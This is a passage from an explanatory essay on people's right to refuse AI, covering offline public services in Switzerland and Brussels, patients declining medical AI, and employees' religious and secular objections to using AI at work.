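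The second point depended on the structure of the article. The burden exception refers to the article's opening list, which includes help with online procedures and a general duty to provide an alternative. The three channels appear in the next paragraph, which the exception does not mention. An office can therefore argue that a particular form of online help would cost too much, but it can't use that argument to close its counter, telephone line and postal service without providing a non-digital equivalent.

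The associations lost the case but got much of what they wanted. The authorities still interpret what "at least equivalent" means, subject to review by a judge. If an office replaced a counter open five days a week with a van that came one morning a month, it would have trouble defending the change, particularly since the legislators had said that quality and waiting times should be no worse than before the service went online.

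The law covers "every user", so someone who could go online but won't can use the counter without giving a reason. The Court's constitutional reasoning is narrower. In its view, the constitution requires no particular form of offline access, but forbids rules that would shut out people who are vulnerable with regard to digital technology. A future legislature might therefore be able to reserve the counter for people who cannot use a website. The constitution also forbids significant cuts to the protection of social rights without reasonable justification, but it is unclear how much that would help someone who can use the website and refuses.

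The exception for work also limits the right. The bookkeeper could renew her own parking permit at a counter, but an authority could require her to file online when she does it for her job. A self-employed carpenter who keeps computers out of his workshop, as some Amish businesses do, would have the same problem with much of his paperwork.

### Who makes sure the offline route exists

The Swiss articles set no opening hours, maximum distance or waiting time, so a resident whose nearest office closes has no obvious standard to cite. Alexander Barclay, Geneva's delegate for digital policy, told Swissinfo before the Zurich vote that the right would evolve as judges interpret it. Geneva already had a directive requiring public services to be available both online and offline before its own vote.

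Neuchâtel's committee expected the article to require no new spending, have no effect on staff and change no other laws in the short term. The data protection commissioner it consulted welcomed the attention but doubted that the article would solve the underlying problems much more effectively than existing rules. He pointed out that there were only 1.8 full-time posts to supervise all data processing by cantonal and municipal bodies. Supervising data is a different task from checking whether counters are open, but the low staffing suggests how easily a right can be granted without enough resources to enforce it.

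Critics consider such rights "more symbolic than useful," as Damien Cottier, a member of the national parliament, put it when parliament rejected a similar federal proposal in 2023. The evidence from Neuchâtel suggests he was largely right about the first few years. The rights may matter more later, when an office wants to close its last counter. A government can usually withdraw its own directive, but removing a right from a cantonal constitution requires another popular vote.

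Brussels has more tools for protecting this right. Authorities must publicize their offline services and keep opening hours that suit the people who use them. They must also submit their plans to the body in charge of the digital transition, which has ten working days to give an opinion and then publishes it. The opinion isn't binding, but an association can cite it in court. Anyone can also check whether an office has a counter, a telephone number and a postal address, which is much easier than judging whether it respects people who live offline.

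### What a second channel costs

Zurich's government gave no cost figure, but a rough one exists for British councils. In 2012, Socitm, an association of public-sector technology managers, put their average cost per transaction at £8.62 face to face, £2.83 by telephone and £0.15 online.

Suppose a city of 200,000 people handles 500,000 transactions a year, a tenth of them at a counter. At those prices, the counter transactions cost £431,000 a year, but would cost £7,500 online. The difference is about £2 per resident a year. The city already saves around £3.8 million a year by handling the other 450,000 transactions online, so keeping the counter means giving up a tenth of the possible savings.

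The cost today is probably higher. Wages have risen since 2012, and an average cost per visit understates the cost at a quiet counter, because the city pays for the room and the clerk whether 20 people come or 200. If nearly everyone goes online, each remaining visit could become very expensive. This is a good argument for the flexibility that the Brussels judgment allows, such as two authorities sharing a counter.

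Cost is a weaker argument against serving people who refuse on principle, because much of the expense would remain without them. Some residents cannot read well, have a disability that makes websites hard to use, or do not own a computer. Once the counter is open for them, a person who dislikes AI adds only the few minutes she spends there. Neuchâtel's forecast of no new spending makes sense because the canton mainly expected to keep analog services it already had. Zurich's initiative would have been more expensive because it also restricted automation in offices' internal work, which could have required staff to decide thousands of routine cases that software now handles.

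### Do older people have a special claim?

Some of the people at that counter will be old, and there is a philosophical argument that older people have a positive right to refuse AI.

The argument starts from the premise that refusal is a reasonable choice. People who run programs for older people often assume that those who avoid technology fear it and need training. But an older woman may object to AI because nobody can explain in ordinary terms how it reaches its answers, or because its training data may portray people her age badly. She may also have better uses for her time. If she has only ten years left to use a new system, learning it takes a larger share of her remaining time than it would for a younger person.

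The next step in the argument is that non-interference would not protect someone who refuses AI. Nobody forces her to use a chatbot, but if cashiers, paper forms and telephone operators all disappear, she is free to refuse only in theory. The argument that others should bear some of the cost of preventing this rests on three reasons. Older people built the world that AI is replacing, and it still gives their lives meaning. They are vulnerable, so they should have priority when there is not enough money to help everyone. And keeping some familiar services open does not endanger others, whereas refusing a vaccine can.

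The practical implications are modest. A utility company might let older customers speak directly to a person, and patients might be able to keep their medical data out of AI systems. The argument leaves open whether everyone who refuses AI should have the same right.

A healthy 30-year-old might refuse AI because she thinks developers built it on stolen work. Her refusal is no more dangerous than an older person's, and her reasons may be just as good. She did not build the world that is disappearing, but that is the least convincing of the three reasons for treating her differently. People now in their seventies also helped to build computers and the internet, and having built something rarely obliges others to maintain it. The real difference is that she is less vulnerable, because she has more time and probably finds new systems easier to learn. But age is only a rough guide to vulnerability,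 since some 75-year-olds are retired programmers and some 30-year-olds cannot read an official letter.

The argument therefore supports giving older people priority when resources are scarce, but it does not show that only they have a claim. It is also an argument for keeping what is familiar, which for now often means services without AI. In 2060, many older people will have used chatbots for most of their lives, and the same reasoning might require society to keep those chatbots running.

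A better reason for public services to include everyone is that people cannot go elsewhere. Unlike a customer whose bank closes its counter, a taxpayer cannot look for another tax office, and she breaks the law if she stops dealing with the one she has. If the state requires people to deal with it, it should offer them, whatever their age, a way that does not depend on a technology they reject, as long as the cost is reasonable. This applies less to private companies, except monopolies, such as some water and electricity suppliers.

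The Brussels rule also avoids a practical problem by serving every user. A counter reserved for older or vulnerable people needs someone to check who qualifies, and many people would find it humiliating to prove that they cannot use a website.

### The clerk may be using AI

Even a good offline service can involve AI. Suppose the bookkeeper, now living in Brussels, fills in a paper form for a housing allowance and gives it to a clerk. The clerk scans it, software extracts the details and checks them against other records, and a language model drafts the reply she receives by post.

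None of the adopted texts prevents this. Neuchâtel's committee wrote that its article does not directly target AI, which lawmakers could deal with separately. The Brussels legislators wanted digital back offices because they expected faster processing and almost no lost files. The Court required non-digital ways to reach a service, but did not consider what software the staff use.

It is less clear whether a person must answer the telephone. The first Brussels draft guaranteed contact with "an agent of the public authority", but the final article mentions only "a telephone service", and an authority might argue that a synthetic voice qualifies. That argument should fail, since the Court treated the telephone as one of three non-digital routes and a conversation with software is hardly non-digital, but the judgment does not settle the point. Legislators could remove the doubt by restoring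 the reference to a human official.

AI may also help keep counters open, because a clerk who uses it to find the right rule in seconds can serve more people in a day. Someone who objects only to using AI herself may welcome this, but someone who wants to avoid any involvement of AI would then depend on a service that AI helps keep open.

Offices could sometimes accommodate people who don't want AI to process their applications, even if a clerk serves them. They could at least tell people at the counter when AI will help process their application, which costs almost nothing. For a simple request such as a parking permit, a clerk could also do the work without AI if asked, as clerks did until recently. But an office that uses AI to select claims for fraud inspection has good reason to include everyone, because people making fraudulent claims would be the most likely to opt out.

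## Patients who refuse medical AI

A patient may speak only to a doctor and not notice that software is reading her scan, drafting the notes of the visit and suggesting a diagnosis. Adults already have the right to refuse medical treatment, even if it would save their lives. In 2020, the ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued that patients should also have a right to refuse AI. AI systems now outperform doctors on some tests of diagnosis, so a patient who refuses AI may be giving up the better option.

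### The weak and the strong right to refuse

Ploug and Holm distinguish a weak and a strong version of the right to refuse medical AI. The weak right covers only what AI does entirely by itself. It lets a patient insist that a physician discuss her preferences with her and check the system's output before anyone acts on it. The strong right lets her keep AI out of her diagnosis and treatment planning altogether. If AI marks suspicious spots on a scan and a radiologist then examines the scan, the hospital has respected the weak right but not the strong one.

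*Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023) reconstructs Ploug and Holm's three arguments. Their argument from autonomy is that a good treatment plan depends on what the patient values, and AI systems could neither hold an open-ended conversation with her about her values nor reliably infer them from data. Health records seldom mention a patient's values, people manage how they appear on social media, and preferences change. Hatherley's own example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments by how likely they were to prolong life, which doesn't suit a patient who would prefer a shorter life in better health.

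The argument from discrimination is that AI systems can be biased against some groups of patients, and doctors may not notice because they can't see how a system reached its answer. Doctors have biases too, but colleagues, professional training, consent rules and fear of losing their reputation restrain them. Ploug and Holm hold that patients should be free to decide whether to take the risk, as long as they have good reason to think that the checks on AI are weaker.

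Hatherley later disputed this comparison in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*. He doubts that the checks on doctors work well, and points out that developers also risk lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Experts also tend to trust their own judgment over an algorithm's, so a doctor may be more likely to act on her own bias than on the software's. This is a fair reply to a general suspicion of AI, but it is less convincing for a patient whose ethnic group barely appears in a system's training data. The legal scholar Nicholson Price compares using AI on such patients to prescribing them a drug tested on people unlike them, and they have good reason to be wary of both.

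Even if both arguments succeed, they support only the weak right. A physician can deal with the mismatch of values by asking the patient what she wants, and may catch the bias by examining the AI's output critically. Ploug and Holm accept this limit, so they need a different argument for keeping AI out altogether.

### Can concern about society justify a strong right?

Their argument for the strong right concerns what AI may do to the health system and society. A patient has a "rational concern" if she can give a consistent explanation of how society might end up in an undesirable state, and the explanation fits the scientific evidence and the reasonable judgment of informed people. She might fear that doctors will lose their skills, that AI will monopolize diagnosis, or that AI systems will take control of important institutions. A careful physician cannot remove this kind of concern. If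 a patient fears that hospitals are becoming dependent on AI, using AI to read her scan adds to that dependence even if a radiologist checks the scan perfectly.

Ploug and Holm give several reasons why patients should be able to act on such concerns. Democracies should be sensitive to the rational concerns of groups of citizens, and liberal societies promote self-determination. Health systems already accommodate minority convictions out of solidarity, such as Jehovah's Witnesses' refusal of blood transfusions. Refusals might also reduce the harm that people fear. Ploug and Holm add that people should be able to act on rational concerns because these respond to evidence.

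A single patient's refusal probably doesn't reduce harm, since a hospital won't change its plans because one person declines. Thousands of refusals might make a difference. A patient may also refuse because she doesn't want to take part in something she considers harmful, whether or not her refusal changes anything.

Hatherley's main objection is that the right to refuse medical AI is far too broad. People have long had rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers control costs by limiting which doctors and treatments they cover, but nobody concludes that each patient has a right to refuse it. So a reasonable worry about a system does not entitle a patient to be exempt from it. But managed care organizes and pays for nearly everything a patient receives, whereas a radiologist can often read one scan without AI. The objection therefore has less force against a right to refuse only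 the uses of AI that a hospital can easily avoid.

Hatherley's other objection is the expense of running parallel systems, which grows as AI is built into basic equipment. If X-ray, MRI and ECG machines all use machine learning, a hospital might have to keep a second set of machines for the few patients who object. Ploug and Holm anticipated this problem and suggested that in such cases the right to refuse AI could shrink to a right to demand less of it. Hatherley thinks this concession severely weakens the rationale for a strong right. That seems too harsh, because dependence on AI is a matter of degree, and someone who worries about it has reason to want less AI even if she can't have none. The concession offers less to a patient who believes any use of AI makes her complicit in a wrong.

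Making the right depend on rational concern at all is also a problem, because a doctor or hospital would have to judge whether each patient's reasons were good enough. A woman whose church forbids AI might fail that test, and so might Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse blood because of scripture and not scientific evidence. Their case supports a right based on respect for people's own convictions, whatever those are. The limits on such a right would come from its consequences, such as serious cost or less care for other patients, so doctors would not have to examine anyone's beliefs.

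### Do doctors have to say that they use AI?

A patient cannot refuse something she doesn't know about. In his 2023 thesis, Hatherley argued that doctors have an ethical duty to disclose their use of AI, partly so that patients can exercise the right to refuse that Ploug and Holm describe. A year later he changed his mind. He still accepts that a strong right to refuse would require disclosure, but he now rejects that right and so thinks it cannot support the duty.

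He also rejects the other common arguments for disclosure. If an AI system is unsafe for some patients, he argues, the hospital should restrict or stop using it. Asking patients to accept the risk shifts responsibility away from hospitals, developers and regulators, who could later use the disclosure as an excuse. A system may also favor certain values, such as a longer life over a more comfortable one, but he argues that textbooks do this too, and doctors don't tell patients which textbooks they have read.

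Some supporters of disclosure reply that AI is different because many patients would change their decision if they knew about it. Hatherley answers that this can't be enough to create a duty to disclose. In a homophobic society many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but he would have no duty to tell them that he is gay. Hatherley also cites the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, who compares AI to the many other things a doctor draws on without mentioning them, including half-remembered lectures and how her last 30 patients did.

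Hatherley's point about safety is persuasive, but he asks only whether doctors do something wrong by not telling patients they use AI, not whether telling them would be better. The comparison with a half-remembered lecture is less convincing, because a lecture does not examine this patient's scan or send her data to a company, and a doctor is less likely to defer to it. The example of the gay doctor shows that a hospital need not help patients act on every preference. But unlike the preference in that example, a wish to avoid software does not insult the doctor or anyone else.

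Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, compare large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, to trainees who take part in an operation. Patients have a recognized interest in knowing who participates in their care, even though a trainee is not a treatment. Temsah and colleagues want doctors to explain whether an LLM is involved, what it does, how closely a human reviews its output, and whether the patient's information leaves the hospital.

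Doctors do not need to explain all this for minor tools such as spell-checkers. A line on the appointment form could tell patients that the clinic uses AI and invite them to ask about it. Whatever doctors must disclose unprompted, they should answer truthfully when a patient asks. This smaller duty gives patients who are determined to refuse AI much of what they need, though it does little for those who would object but never think to ask.

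AI note-taking is the easiest case because the doctor can switch the tool off and type the notes herself, which takes a few more minutes. The tool listens to the consultation and drafts the record, so it may capture details that the patient has told nobody else, and a company outside the clinic may process them. The doctor should ask before the conversation starts, because a patient who finds out halfway through has already lost the chance to refuse. Temsah and colleagues include documentation among the uses that doctors should disclose. They also warn doctors not to put identifiable information into publicly available language models unless their institution has approved the system and confirmed its safeguards.

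### What the law gives patients

Article 22 of the GDPR gives European patients something close to the weak right, but it offers little once a doctor properly reviews the AI's output. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* finds that neither EU nor Council of Europe law explicitly recognizes a patient's right to avoid automated medical decisions. It is also unclear whether the patient's right to adequate information obliges health professionals to disclose the use of AI at every step. The Council of Europe's *Potential impact of AI on the doctor-patient relationship* links transparency about AI to the informed consent required by the Oviedo Convention, a treaty on human rights and medicine. But a patient who consents to a scan has not necessarily been asked about each tool that will read it. The EU's AI Act won't settle the matter soon because its rules for medical devices have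 been delayed.

*Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* explains that patients in Britain may refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI. However, professionals have discretion over how a laboratory processes samples, which tests a hospital offers, and how public money is spent on them. It is therefore uncertain whether a patient who agrees to a biopsy could stop AI from analyzing the slides.

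Cohen concluded that US informed consent law does not support a general duty to disclose the use of medical AI. Hatherley's thesis suggested two exceptions, for doctors with a financial stake in the system's developer and doctors with little experience of using it. These conclusions concern informed consent, and a state could still create a separate duty by statute.

Several proposals would give patients more rights. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* describes a proposed EU charter of digital patients' rights, which includes rights not to be subject to automated medical decisions and to have meaningful human contact. Holm (2024) treats a right to know that AI was involved, and how, as the minimum, and also lists a right to refuse AI or receive "human only" care. A commentary with Ploug as lead author, summarized in the Royal Society of Medicine's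 *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination*, calls for rights to an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, and to a second opinion.

A second opinion would help a patient who doubts an AI diagnosis, but it isn't a substitute for refusing AI. Ploug and Holm (2023) say in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* that the second opinion need not come from a physician. If it came from another AI system, a patient who wanted no AI would be worse off than before.

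### When AI is better than the doctor

Much of this debate took place when AI seemed likely to remain the doctor's assistant. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced results that weaken this assumption. Microsoft tested MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work together like a panel of doctors. It starts with limited information about a case, asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the answers come in. Generalist physicians worked through the same kind of simulated cases.

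EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes unusually difficult ones. Physicians found it in 36% when they could consult textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they could not. On more typical cases from emergency departments, the AI was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

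The results for emergency cases matter more to most people who refuse AI, because few of them will ever have a disease rare enough to appear in a medical journal. If the same gap held in practice, the AI would correctly diagnose 33 more patients in every hundred, though the gap may well be smaller. As Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out, the physicians were not specialists working together, as they normally would be on a difficult hospital case. The study also did not measure whether anyone's health improved. Microsoft plans to test the system with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Still, the gap is too large for a doctor to tell patients that refusing AI makes no difference.

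Better AI weakens the arguments for the weak right. Current chatbots can ask a patient what matters to her and adjust their advice, which Ploug and Holm thought AI could not do. If hospitals also test AI for bias more thoroughly than they test their staff, the argument from discrimination no longer applies. A physician's review could do harm, since a doctor who is less accurate than the software will sometimes overrule a correct diagnosis.

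The argument from rational concern does not weaken in the same way. One concern Ploug and Holm listed was that AI might outmatch physicians. As AI becomes more accurate, hospitals become more likely to depend on it, and patients who object to that dependence stand to lose more by refusing AI.

### Declining AI and asking for something equally good

Patients have an accepted right to refuse treatment even when it works. A Jehovah's Witness can turn down a transfusion that would almost certainly save her, and her doctor cannot overrule her by citing the survival rate. Likewise, an AI's 83% score doesn't oblige a patient to accept its use. The score does affect what her doctor should tell her, because she can't make an informed refusal without knowing what she is giving up. The doctor should give her the best evidence for patients like her, or say so if there is none.

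Refusing AI differs from refusing a transfusion. A patient who refuses blood is keeping a substance out of her body, and the doctor respects her refusal by not giving it. Software that reads a scan never touches her, and if she refuses it but still wants a diagnosis, someone has to do the work another way. Temsah and colleagues therefore give more weight to her negative claim, that the hospital stop using AI on her or her data, than to a positive claim on its staff, time and equipment.

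Patients have a strong claim to decline AI. For example, they should be able to keep AI note-taking tools off, keep their records from being used to train new systems, and decline an AI diagnosis without losing other care they need.

When the AI is more accurate than any available doctor, a hospital cannot give a patient who refuses it an equally accurate human diagnosis, however much it spends. The hospital could narrow the gap by paying two specialists to confer, but it could not meet a legal right to human care of equal quality. It can reasonably owe the patient competent human care where it has the staff, and an honest account of how the two options compare.

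This is less than some refusers want, but more than the freedom to stay away from the hospital. Temsah and colleagues recommend that doctors find out exactly what the patient objects to, work out which uses they can safely avoid, explain the alternatives, and record what both sides agreed. This conversation can make the problem much smaller, because a patient who says "no AI" may object only to a company storing her data.

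### A scan without AI

Suppose the bookkeeper has had a cough for two months, and her doctor orders a CT scan of her chest. At this hospital, AI marks suspicious spots and a radiologist then reviews the images. The bookkeeper asks to have a radiologist read her scan without AI. The figures below are invented.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's time | 8 minutes | 20 minutes |
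| Wait for the result | 1 day | Up to 7 days |
| Cancers missed | 4 in 100 | 10 in 100 |

The delay mostly affects the patient who refused AI. She waits longer because only a few of the hospital's radiologists still read scans without it. For a cough that has lasted two months, six more days will probably make little difference. But if she had arrived with signs of a stroke, the same refusal could leave her unable to speak, and the doctor should tell her so plainly.

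The request takes 12 minutes of a radiologist's time, which costs the hospital $48 at a hypothetical $240 an hour. It also affects other patients, because the radiologist could have read one and a half other scans in that time. A few such requests would hardly affect the queue. If a third of patients made them, people who had accepted AI would wait noticeably longer, and the hospital could fairly limit how many scans it reads without AI. Charging patients the $48 would be a worse solution, because only those who could afford it would be able to refuse.

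The risk is mainly hers. If 5% of patients with a scan like hers have cancer, the additional chance that the radiologist misses a cancer she has is:

5% × (10% − 4%) = 0.3%

That is 3 in 1,000, which many people would accept for something they care about. If her symptoms made cancer as likely as not, it would be 3 in 100. The doctor should give her a figure for her own situation, because she can learn little about her risk from the software's general accuracy. A parent who refused the AI reading for a child would have a much weaker claim, because the child would bear the risk. The patient's own claim would also be weaker if her cough might be tuberculosis, which she could pass on to others, although a lab test of her sputum might settle that without AI.

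The radiologist also takes on some risk, because the family may sue if she misses a tumor that the software would probably have found. A record of the patient's refusal should protect her from blame for not using AI, but not for a careless reading. Courts may eventually expect doctors to use AI wherever it is clearly better. Hospitals would then be reluctant to offer care without it unless the law recognized a patient's informed refusal.

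A hospital may not be able to fully grant a patient's request to avoid AI. If the scanner itself uses machine learning to construct the image, the hospital may have no other machine to use. The staff should tell her this before the scan, so that she can decide whether having a radiologist read the image without AI is enough for her.

Unlike refusing a transfusion, refusing to have AI read a scan is easy to reverse for a while. The hospital keeps the images, so AI can still read them a week later if the patient changes her mind. If the radiologist finds something ambiguous, the doctor could reasonably ask her once more whether she wants AI to check it, but should stop asking if she refuses again.

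The invented figure of 10 missed cancers in 100 also depends on the radiologist being in practice at reading scans without AI. Temsah and colleagues warn that clinicians may lose skills as language models become routine, which would make refusing AI riskier every year. Hospitals could slow this by having radiologists read a share of all scans before they see the AI's result. That would take extra time, but the hospital would have staff who can work when the software fails, and it could regularly check whether the AI is still as good as its developer promised.

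## Workers who refuse to use AI

Employers generally decide how their staff do the work, so an employee who refuses to use an AI tool may lose her job, whereas a patient who refuses an AI reading of her scan can still expect treatment. In the United States, the main legal protection for an individual employee who refuses applies only if her objection is religious.

The software engineer Erin Maus, a Unitarian Universalist, relied on that protection in April 2026 when she asked her employer to exempt her from using AI, citing environmental and ethical objections. She consulted an employment lawyer and her local minister, and the employer agreed in mid-May. Religion Clause's *Will Next Battles for Religious Accommodation Be Objections To AI?* (2026) quotes Business Insider's account of the case.

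### How US law treats a religious objection

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employers with at least 15 employees. If a job requirement conflicts with an employee's sincere religious belief and she tells her employer, the employer must reasonably accommodate her unless that would cause "undue hardship".

The threshold for sincerity is low. Sargeant, Tapuro and VanFleteren (2026), in *AI and the Workplace*, explain that an employee doesn't have to show that her religious leaders or fellow believers agree with her. This helps people who object to AI, since no major religion has banned it outright, according to HRD's *Can an employee refuse to use AI for religious reasons?*

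Hardship used to be easy for employers to prove. After a 1977 Supreme Court decision, lower courts let them refuse any accommodation that cost more than a trivial amount. The Court rejected that reading in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), a case about a mail carrier who would not work on Sundays. An employer must now show "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business", according to the ruling as quoted in the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights' *Religious Accommodations Brown Bag Outline* (2026).

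As of mid-2026, no US court appears to have decided whether an employer must excuse a worker from using AI. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, doesn't appear to have issued guidance on this either. Its June 4 enforcement plan makes religious accommodation a priority, but the line quoted in FordHarrison's *Employers Should Prepare for Religious Objections to Workplace AI Use* does not mention AI. Maus's exemption was one employer's decision and does not bind other employers.

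The nearest precedent is the case of Beverly Butcher Jr., a coal miner who believed that using his employer's hand scanner to record his attendance would link him to the Mark of the Beast, a sign of allegiance to the Antichrist. He won before a federal jury in 2015, and the court awarded him $586,860, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Employees religious objection to using AI for work* (2026). The company had let two workers with injured hands type in a number instead, so doing the same for Butcher would have cost it practically nothing. Many objections to AI will be harder to accommodate, because employers often introduce AI to get more work out of each hour, whereas the scanner only recorded attendance.

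### An employee told to draft every letter with AI

Suppose the bookkeeper gets the job she applied for, at an accounting firm with 30 employees, and the firm then tells its staff to draft all client letters with AI. She believes she must answer to God for every word she signs, and that presenting a machine's words as her own is a form of lying.

Her belief is religious. Title VII would not help her if she had said only that AI writes badly. The firm would have little reason to doubt her sincerity unless, say, she regularly had a chatbot write her letters at home. Her belief also clearly conflicts with her job, because the firm requires what her belief forbids. There might be no conflict if she could write the letters herself and the firm used AI only to check the figures.

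The obvious accommodation is to let her write the letters herself. HR Dive reports a similar suggestion, that an employee who objects to an AI-powered search engine could use other technology or even a printed reference book. The firm doesn't have to choose the solution she likes best, and could instead give her comparable work that involves no letters.

The remaining question is how much her refusal costs the firm. Assume that a letter takes 5 minutes with AI and 20 without it, and that an hour of staff time costs the firm $40. The table compares her with a colleague whose whole job is writing to clients.

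| | Bookkeeper | Correspondence clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Letters per week | 12 | 100 |
| Extra time without AI | 3 hours | 25 hours |
| Extra cost per week | $120 | $1,000 |
| Extra cost over 50 weeks | $6,000 | $50,000 |

*Groff* sets no dollar limit, but a firm of this size would struggle to show that $6,000 a year is a substantial cost. It would have a much better case against the clerk, who would need most of a week for letters that a colleague using AI could finish in about a day. The law could therefore protect one employee and not the other, even though they hold the same belief.

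The firm's past conduct matters too. If it already lets a senior accountant who dislikes AI write his own letters, a jury may wonder why it can't do the same for the bookkeeper, as HR Dive notes. Under *Groff*, extra work for her colleagues counts as hardship only if it affects the business, and their annoyance at her religion does not count.

An exemption can also lose much of its value at the next performance review. National Law Review predicts that some workers will ask employers to disregard their abstinence from AI when measuring performance. The firm should drop any target for how often the bookkeeper uses AI, because her exemption allows her not to use it. A target for how many letters she finishes is harder to object to, because the firm is paying for the letters. As AI improves and saves more time, employers will find it easier to prove hardship, so the law will protect objectors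 least in the jobs where AI saves the most time.

### What *Magnifica Humanitas* says about work

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is dated May 15, 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical that began modern Catholic teaching on labor. According to Sargeant and colleagues, the pope warns that AI could deepen inequality, defends the dignity of human work, and wants AI to support human judgment and work rather than displace them. Solowey, Steinberg and Evans (2026) note in *Flashpoints In Focus* that he repeatedly compares AI to the Tower of Babel.

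Even so, the encyclical calls for responsible development and use of AI. It doesn't tell Catholics to avoid AI, and it gives little support to refusing it altogether.

A Catholic employee could still base a narrower refusal on the encyclical. If the accounting firm told her to send AI-drafted letters without reading them, she could fairly object that the software was replacing her judgment. Refusing to use AI at all would go beyond the pope's position, but Title VII might protect her anyway. Sargeant and colleagues caution employers not to deny a request just because the encyclical doesn't support it, since the employee's own belief is what counts.

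The encyclical's concern about displaced work applies mainly to employers, because an employee who refuses to use an AI tool can still lose her job to it.

### Should secular conscience count?

Title VII would probably not have protected an atheist engineer at Maus's company who made the same environmental and ethical objections in the same words. In February 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against three Illinois school employees who had refused Covid vaccination, holding that the law does not cover moral objections without a religious basis (Religion Clause, 2026). Slides by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, *Navigating Religious Accommodation Requests and Legal Risk* (2026), list idolatry as a religious objection to AI and environmental harm as a secular one.

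An objection stated in religious terms can still fail if a court treats it as secular. Religion Clause also covers the case of a medical center employee who objected to Covid vaccination and then to the regular testing her employer offered instead. She believed that the test swabs carried a carcinogen and that her faith required her to protect her body. The judges treated her objection as secular, and in April 2026 their court declined to rehear the case. An employee who refuses to use AI because she believes God commands care for creation could face the same problem if a court treats her belief that data centers harm the environment as a scientific opinion.

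The best argument for limiting the exemption to religion is that it gives employers a boundary. Many people have ethical doubts about some part of their job, and a company could not function if every doubt excused them from a task. But this boundary excludes less than it seems, because the law already protects a religious belief that only one person holds. The hardship test would also limit the burden of accommodating an atheist, just as it does for a believer.

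Courts can distinguish serious convictions from opinions without asking whether someone believes in God. In a 2009 British case, an employment tribunal treated a manager's belief in a moral duty to act on climate change as a protected philosophical belief. To qualify, the belief had to be genuine, serious and more than an opinion based on current information. The EEOC's own guidelines also define religion to include moral beliefs held with the strength of traditional religious views, a definition that is hard to reconcile with the February ruling.

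Justice Douglas argued in *Yoder* that secular conscience should count on the same terms as religious conscience, and it should. An employee has a claim of conscience if she thinks that using AI would make her complicit in a wrong, but her employer may overrule her if she objects only that AI writes dull letters, because that is a professional opinion.

For now, secular objectors in the US may be safer acting together. Sargeant and colleagues note that federal labor law can protect employees who jointly raise concerns about AI, and that unions have begun to bargain over its introduction. But the law generally protects the employees' complaint and does not entitle them to keep refusing the work.

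### Three grounds for a general right

In *Il diritto di rifiutare l'intelligenza artificiale* ("The right to refuse artificial intelligence"), an article on Italian and European law, Da Ros (2025) argues that the law could recognize such a right without requiring a religious reason. Da Ros offers three grounds and illustrates two with people the BBC interviewed.

One reason for refusing to use AI is to protect the environment. Florence Achery, who runs yoga retreats in London, avoids AI largely because of the energy that data centers consume. Da Ros connects such refusals with the Italian constitution, which has explicitly protected the environment since 2022. But the state's duty to protect the environment does not obviously give employees the right to refuse a particular tool, since the same reasoning would also let them refuse to drive a company van.

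The effect of one person's refusal may be tiny as well. Da Ros cites an estimate of 0.43 watt-hours for a query to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. If the bookkeeper used five queries for each of her 12 weekly letters, they would consume:

12 × 5 × 0.43 = 25.8 watt-hours

That is about a quarter of the electricity needed to boil a liter of water. Newer systems that work on a task for hours can use far more, and by the same estimate the model used as much electricity in total as 35,000 American homes. Still, for someone drafting letters, refusing AI on environmental grounds makes more sense as an objection to taking part than as a way to reduce emissions.

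The second ground for refusal is dignity in care. Da Ros worries that AI could weaken empathy between doctors and patients and make patients feel like statistics. The Italian medical code lets a doctor refuse work that conflicts with her conscience or scientific convictions, unless this would seriously and immediately harm someone's health. The doctor must also give patients the information they need to get the service elsewhere. Da Ros argues that a doctor who refuses AI would protect the patient's right to health, because traditional methods remain valid.

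A doctor's refusal to use AI is harder to defend now that AI does better than physicians on some tests of diagnosis. Patients can accept the risk of going without AI for themselves, but a doctor who refuses to use it imposes that risk on them. She should therefore tell her patients that she doesn't use AI, and a colleague should be available to use it for those who want it. If she is the only doctor on duty in an emergency department, she should use AI despite her objection.

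The third ground is freedom of thought. Sierra Hansen, another of the BBC's interviewees, believes that people who hand simple tasks to ChatGPT stop solving problems themselves. Da Ros links this to the long-standing principle that nobody may control what a person thinks. Requiring an accountant to use a drafting tool falls far short of controlling her thoughts, and employers have always told people how to work. The ground is more convincing when an employer requires someone to present a machine's judgment as her own, as when a teacher has to sign an AI-written assessment of a pupil she has barely read about.

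European law already protects something close to a right to refuse AI. Under the AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, or to override its output. Da Ros acknowledges that this is not a general right to refuse. The rule is meant to prevent harm, so it helps an overseer who thinks the system is wrong about a case more than one who objects to AI itself.

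None of the three grounds justifies a right to refuse every use of AI in every job. Italian law on conscientious objection to military service, abortion and animal experiments, which Da Ros also discusses, is a more workable model. It lets people refuse specific acts, whether or not they are religious. A similar law could let a nurse decline to use a chatbot to comfort dying patients but still require her to use the hospital's scheduling software.

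### A right to AI

Da Ros discusses the right to refuse alongside a proposed right to AI. Casonato (2023) includes the right to AI among four new rights in *Unlocking the Synergy*. Under this proposal, people would be entitled to services in which AI assists a human professional, because everyone has a right to share in the benefits of science. If patients and clients have this right, professionals have a duty to use AI, and some will object to it.

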